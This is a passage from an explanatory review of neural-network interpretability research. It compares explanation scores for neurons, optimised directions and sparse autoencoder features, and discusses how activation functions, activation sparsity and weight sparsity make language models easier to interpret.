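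This fits the shrinking share of Rosetta neurons, since a random sample from a larger model would contain fewer of them. The features covered natural languages, sources of text and programming languages. A neuron that responds only to French legal documents might be monosemantic but single out "French" less clearly than a general French neuron. If larger models have more specialised neurons, some of the decline may come from labels that are too coarse for them.

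### Telling the causes of a low score apart

A neuron can have a low explanation score for at least three reasons: it mixes concepts, it represents a single concept that people have no word for, or the explainer missed something simple. Elhage and colleagues allow for features without a name. For example, they say that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that people don't initially understand.

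Each cause predicts different results when researchers change the explanation or the examples:

| Cause | Better explainer, one short description | List of several concepts | People see all but one group of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed concepts | Score stays low | Score rises with each concept, then levels off near 1 | They can't predict the missing group |
| One concept without a word | Score stays low | Score rises, but new kinds of example keep turning up | They may recognise the missing group |
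| Missed simple concept | Score rises sharply | Little further gain | They recognise the missing group |

The tests in the first two columns are easy to automate. In the simple model above, an explanation of a neuron that responds to four concepts should score 0.50 if it names one of them, 0.71 if it names two, 0.87 if it names three and 1 if it names all four. Researchers would need to score each list of concepts on new texts and limit its length, because a long enough list can describe almost any neuron.

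The last test helps when a list is ambiguous. A neuron that responds to anything held in a hand could look like it responds to a mixture of cups, phones and umbrellas. Someone who has seen it respond to held cups and phones could probably guess that it will also respond to a held umbrella, but not to a cup on a table. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and nobody who had seen it respond only to cats would predict the cars. The query images would have to be chosen so that people couldn't easily find the right answer by ruling out the others.

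A concept that people can't recognise even from examples would fail this test just as a mixture would. To distinguish the two, researchers can divide the inputs that activate the neuron into groups and check whether a feature direction responds to one group but not the others. If such directions predict the model's behaviour better than the neuron does, the neuron is probably a mixture. If every attempt to split it makes the predictions worse, a single unfamiliar concept becomes more likely. This check is more informative than finding a matching neuron in another model, since mixtures may recur too.

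## Experiments that change the unit of analysis or the training

If neurons get low interpretability scores because they mix concepts, explaining feature directions instead should raise the scores without any change to the model. If the model's features are themselves hard to describe, changing the unit won't help much, and researchers would have to train the model differently. Researchers have tried both approaches, but few of their experiments compare models of different sizes.

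### Searching for directions that GPT-4 can explain

Besides explaining neurons, Bills and colleagues searched for directions with high explanation scores. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure. It starts from a random direction v, whose activation at token t is the weighted sum v·aₜ of the layer's activations, and then repeats two steps:

1. GPT-4 writes an explanation of the direction and simulates its activations sₜ from that explanation, as it would for a neuron.
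2. A program holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts v to increase the correlation between v·aₜ and sₜ.

Suppose neuron A responds equally to "cat" and "car", and neuron B responds only to "car". On a text made up of "cat", "car", "tree" and "road", the explanation "cats" would score 0.58 for neuron A. The direction A − B responds only to "cat", so the same explanation would score 1. The second step moves v towards such combinations.

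In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a score of 0.718 is better than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons.

The comparison favours the directions because the search adjusts them to fit their explanations, while the neurons stay fixed. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, and a search with that many adjustable weights could match almost any pattern across a few hundred tokens. The scores are therefore much more informative if they come from texts that the search didn't use. Even on new texts, the directions have been selected for being easy to explain, while 0.147 is the average for all neurons.

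A direction may also score highly even though the model never uses it. A weighted sum of thousands of activations can detect many properties of a text, including some that have no effect on the model's output. Researchers could test for this by changing the activation along the direction and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Still, the same explainer and simulator got much higher scores in the same layer when the units were directions instead of single neurons. GPT-4's weakness therefore can't fully explain the neurons' low scores, and part of the difficulty comes from using the neuron as the unit. The result doesn't show how much of the layer's activity such directions cover, or whether they are as easy to find in larger models.

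### Sparse autoencoder features compared with neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid part of this unfairness, because their training takes no account of explanations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score SAE features and neurons from two smaller models. These are the median scores on the fuzzing and detection tests, where guessing gives about 0.5:

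| Units | Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing | Gemma 2 9B, detection | Llama 3.1 8B, fuzzing | Llama 3.1 8B, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, largest dictionary | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Neurons, 32 most active | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, 256 most active | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

In the last two rows, a neuron counts as active on a token only if it is among the 32 or 256 most active neurons there. Tightening the limit raised the neurons' scores slightly. Gemma's SAE has about 30 to 66 active features per token, depending on the layer, so the number of active units alone doesn't explain the gap. But those features come from a pool of about 131,000, so each one is probably active much less often than a neuron.

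The fuzzing scores of Gemma's features and neurons also overlap. A quarter of the features scored below 0.67, and a quarter of the neurons (with the limit of 32) scored above 0.70.

Llama's neurons did about as badly as features from an SAE with random weights, which scored 0.55 and 0.54. Choi and colleagues got much better results on the same model by choosing among many explanations, so this poor result doesn't mean the neurons can't be explained. But a short explanation from a single attempt works much better for SAE features than for neurons.

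The ranking of the two models also depends on the unit, as it did for some pairs of vision models. Gemma's neurons scored higher than Llama's, but its SAE features scored lower. The SAEs differ in training data and dictionary size, so this isn't clean evidence that Llama's features are more legible.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested whether the advantage of SAE features depends on strongly activating texts. Scoring on random texts alone lowered the scores considerably, but SAE features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers. The researchers think this method understates the advantage, because sparse features are seldom active on random texts.

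Some SAE features are hard to explain from the texts that activate them but easy to explain from their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple theme. The team therefore also amplified features during text generation and measured how much more predictable each explanation became to a language model that read the resulting text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test.

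Paulo and colleagues argue that explaining a unit from its inputs means approximating all the computation before it, which may be difficult in a highly capable model. The unit's effect on the output could still be simple. Explanation scores could then fall as models grow, even if people could easily learn what the units do by changing their activations.

### Comparing SAE features across model sizes

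Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are too close in size to show a trend. A proper test would train SAEs in the same way on several models from one family, but the SAEs could be matched by total features or by features per dimension. For example, if one model's layer has 1,000 dimensions and another's has 4,000, SAEs with 16,000 features each have 16 features per dimension in the small model and four in the large one. Keeping the ratio at 16 would require 64,000 features for the large model.

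Dictionary size could affect a comparison of model sizes. Increasing Gemma's dictionary from about 16,000 to 131,000 features raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76 and the detection score from 0.70 to 0.74, but *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports consistent scores across dictionary sizes. A comparison of model sizes should therefore try both a fixed number of features and a fixed ratio.

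In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of these models with random weights. In many settings, SAE features from the random and trained models got similar explanation scores. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both kinds of model about equally well.

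One plausible reason is that a random network's activations still depend on the words it receives. An SAE might find a direction that responds to the word "stop", and an explainer could describe it correctly, but the explanation would describe the input text and not anything the network had learned.

Heap and colleagues show that an SAE trained on an untrained model can score as well as one trained on a trained model. Trained models may still have meaningful features, but a high average score can't establish that an SAE has found them. Their control differs from the SAE with random weights, whose low scores on Gemma show that training the SAE makes a difference.

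A trend in interpretability scores with model size is hard to interpret without a random baseline at each size. Suppose SAE features scored 0.70 in a small model and 0.80 in a large one. If versions of the two models with random weights also scored 0.70 and 0.80, the increase would not be evidence of what the larger model had learned in training. Heap and colleagues recommend using such baselines routinely, together with measures of how abstract the features are.

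### Problems that an average over SAE features can hide

An SAE can have a high average score even if its most active features are still polysemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that features with a larger share of the total activation were systematically less interpretable. These features were also more redundant, meaning that several of them pointed in nearly the same direction. They define the share, or dominance, of feature i on input x as

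ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ|fⱼ(x)|,

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. In SAEs with thousands of features, the ten that are active most often account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some SAEs their share is above 30%.

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, ten of which score 0.55 and the rest 0.80. The unweighted average is almost exactly 0.80. Weighting the scores by activation lowers the average to 0.78 if the ten low-scoring features account for 7.8% of the activation, and to 0.725 if they account for 30%. In a typical SAE, then, the ten most frequent features alone wouldn't change the average much, but other dominant features may add to the effect.

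Zhang and Wang also found that sparser SAEs tend to have more dominant features. They ask whether stronger limits on activity separate concepts or mainly suppress minor features. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because when fewer features are active, each has a larger share on average. The overall pattern also doesn't show whether dominant features become more polysemantic as the subject model grows.

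SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of a layer's activations, and explanation scores for SAE features don't cover that part. In the vision transformers that Colin and colleagues studied, this reconstruction error accounted for up to about 29% of the variation.

What an SAE's reconstruction misses can affect the model's behaviour. *Self-Ablating Transformers* measures how well a small language model works when the reconstruction replaces the activations of one layer. The ordinary model scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean the model keeps more of its performance.

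If SAEs reconstructed 90% of the variation in a small model's activations and 75% in a large model's, their features could have the same average explanation score even though people would understand less of the large model's activity. Researchers comparing model sizes would need to report both reconstruction error and explanation scores.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) results support the view that neurons are often poor units of analysis, but they don't show that better units remove the difficulty of interpretation. Some of it may remain in the dominant features and in the activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

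### Activation functions that favour single neurons

Training can also make neurons themselves easier to explain. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function that gives the strongest inputs in a layer an advantage over weaker ones:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

If four neurons have inputs 4, 0, 0 and 0, the function outputs 3.79 for the first neuron and zero for the others. If the inputs are 2, 2, 2 and 2, it outputs 0.5 for each. Both sets of inputs have the same overall strength (the root of the sum of squares is 4), but the function keeps about 95% of it in the first case and 25% in the second. This favors representing a feature with one neuron instead of spreading it over several.

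Even in SoLU models, though, neurons in later layers were harder to describe than those in early ones.

Bills and colleagues also trained models with different activation functions, including one designed to make activations sparse, and found that this improved explanation scores. Scores therefore don't depend only on the explainer and the task of predicting text. But an activation function affects both what a model learns and how it assigns features to neurons, so it's unclear from the higher scores which change made the neurons easier to explain.

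*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) changes more of the architecture. Its CRATE models have sparse coding built in, so they represent each input with few active components. The paper reports that their neurons are markedly more interpretable than GPT-2's across layers and at a range of model sizes, the largest having 12 layers. This shows that the architecture matters, but not that it removes an effect of size, since scores could still rise, fall or stay level as both kinds of model grow.

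### Training with few active neurons

*Self-Ablating Transformers* adds gates to an ordinary transformer during training. The gates switch off all but the k most relevant units. The procedure trains the model to predict text well both with and without the gates. The researchers remove the gates after training, which leaves a model with the ordinary transformer architecture.

The experiments used small models, based on one with three million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The version whose neurons were explained, with k = 2, had an average explanation score of 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 16% higher than the ordinary model's (6.66 compared with 5.73). The largest increase in any version was 22%, slightly more than the 20% stated in the paper's text.

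The gain in legibility is small, and the gated model's worse predictions make that gain hard to interpret, because a model that has learned less may have simpler neurons whether or not it was trained with gates. Comparing the gated model with an ordinary one of equal perplexity would test this.

Results from SAEs suggest that the gates did more than line up the same features with individual neurons. SAEs trained on the output of one layer in each model used an average of 7.22 active features per token for the ordinary model and 4.57 for the gated one, and their reconstructions preserved more of the gated model's performance (0.71 against 0.63). An SAE isn't restricted to neuron directions, so realigning the features with neurons shouldn't have improved its results. The gated model's representation seems to have become simpler, perhaps partly because the model lost some information. The difficulty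 here appears to lie partly in the model and not just in the choice of unit, though this rests on single training runs.

Korznikov and colleagues provide the matched comparison that *Self-Ablating Transformers* lacks. Their main sparse model keeps only the eight most active neurons in a layer and switches off the others. They compared it with ordinary models using the same sorting test as in their size comparison:

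| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Ordinary, same prediction error | 1,024 | 0.605 |

The sparse model scored 0.26 higher than a smaller ordinary model that predicts text equally well, so better legibility didn't require worse predictions. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the smaller model's predictions. It also scored 0.20 higher than an ordinary model of the same width, about twice the gain from widening the ordinary model 32-fold.

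This is strong evidence that training affects how legible neurons are at a given level of performance. The test may somewhat favour sparse neurons, since it is based on whether a text activates the neuron at all, and that distinction is clearer for a neuron that is usually off. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The result leaves open whether the ordinary models' features are harder to explain or are similar features stored in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Researchers could test this by training an SAE on the ordinary model with the same prediction error and scoring its features on the same test. If the features scored about 0.87, with little reconstruction error, the main problem would be using neurons as the unit of analysis. If they scored much lower, the ordinary model's features would probably be harder to explain, unless the SAE had failed to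 find them. In either case, the models are too small to settle the question for large language models.

### Training with few connections

A model can also have sparse weights, meaning that most of its connections are zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training models with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections per neuron. A neuron in an ordinary network may have thousands of connections, which makes it hard to trace what the neuron depends on even when its meaning is clear.

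*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) measures how weight sparsity affects circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. The researchers removed as much of each model as they could while keeping it able to do a task, then averaged the size of what remained over several tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in the weight-sparse model than in an ordinary model with comparable prediction error. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

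A smaller circuit has fewer parts to understand, but each part may still be hard to describe. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can explain single weights. It compares two weight-sparse models, one trained on code and one on simple stories, with two ordinary models, Pythia-70M and one trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, unlike in the ordinary models. This result is expected if sparsity reduces the mixing of meanings that makes a weight between two polysemantic neurons hard to interpret.

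A weight-sparse model may need many more neurons than an ordinary one to reach the same prediction error, and comparing models with similar error hides this drawback. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports only that such models retain "some language modeling capability". OpenAI suggests there may be a practical way to train larger systems that people can understand. The 16-fold difference comes from comparing two ways of training at similar performance, not a small sparse model with a large one, so it doesn't show this. It does suggest that ordinary training makes circuits for simple tasks much more tangled than good text prediction requires.

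Replacing neurons with SAE features wouldn't by itself remove these extra connections, so this part of the difficulty lies in the model. A sparse model also doesn't directly explain an ordinary model people already use. To connect the two, the researchers trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. Training required the combined system to keep predicting text well when some layers came from the sparse model and others from the ordinary one. If the bridges preserve enough of the ordinary model's computation, researchers could study a circuit in the sparse model and then test whether changing the matching activations in the ordinary model has the same effect.
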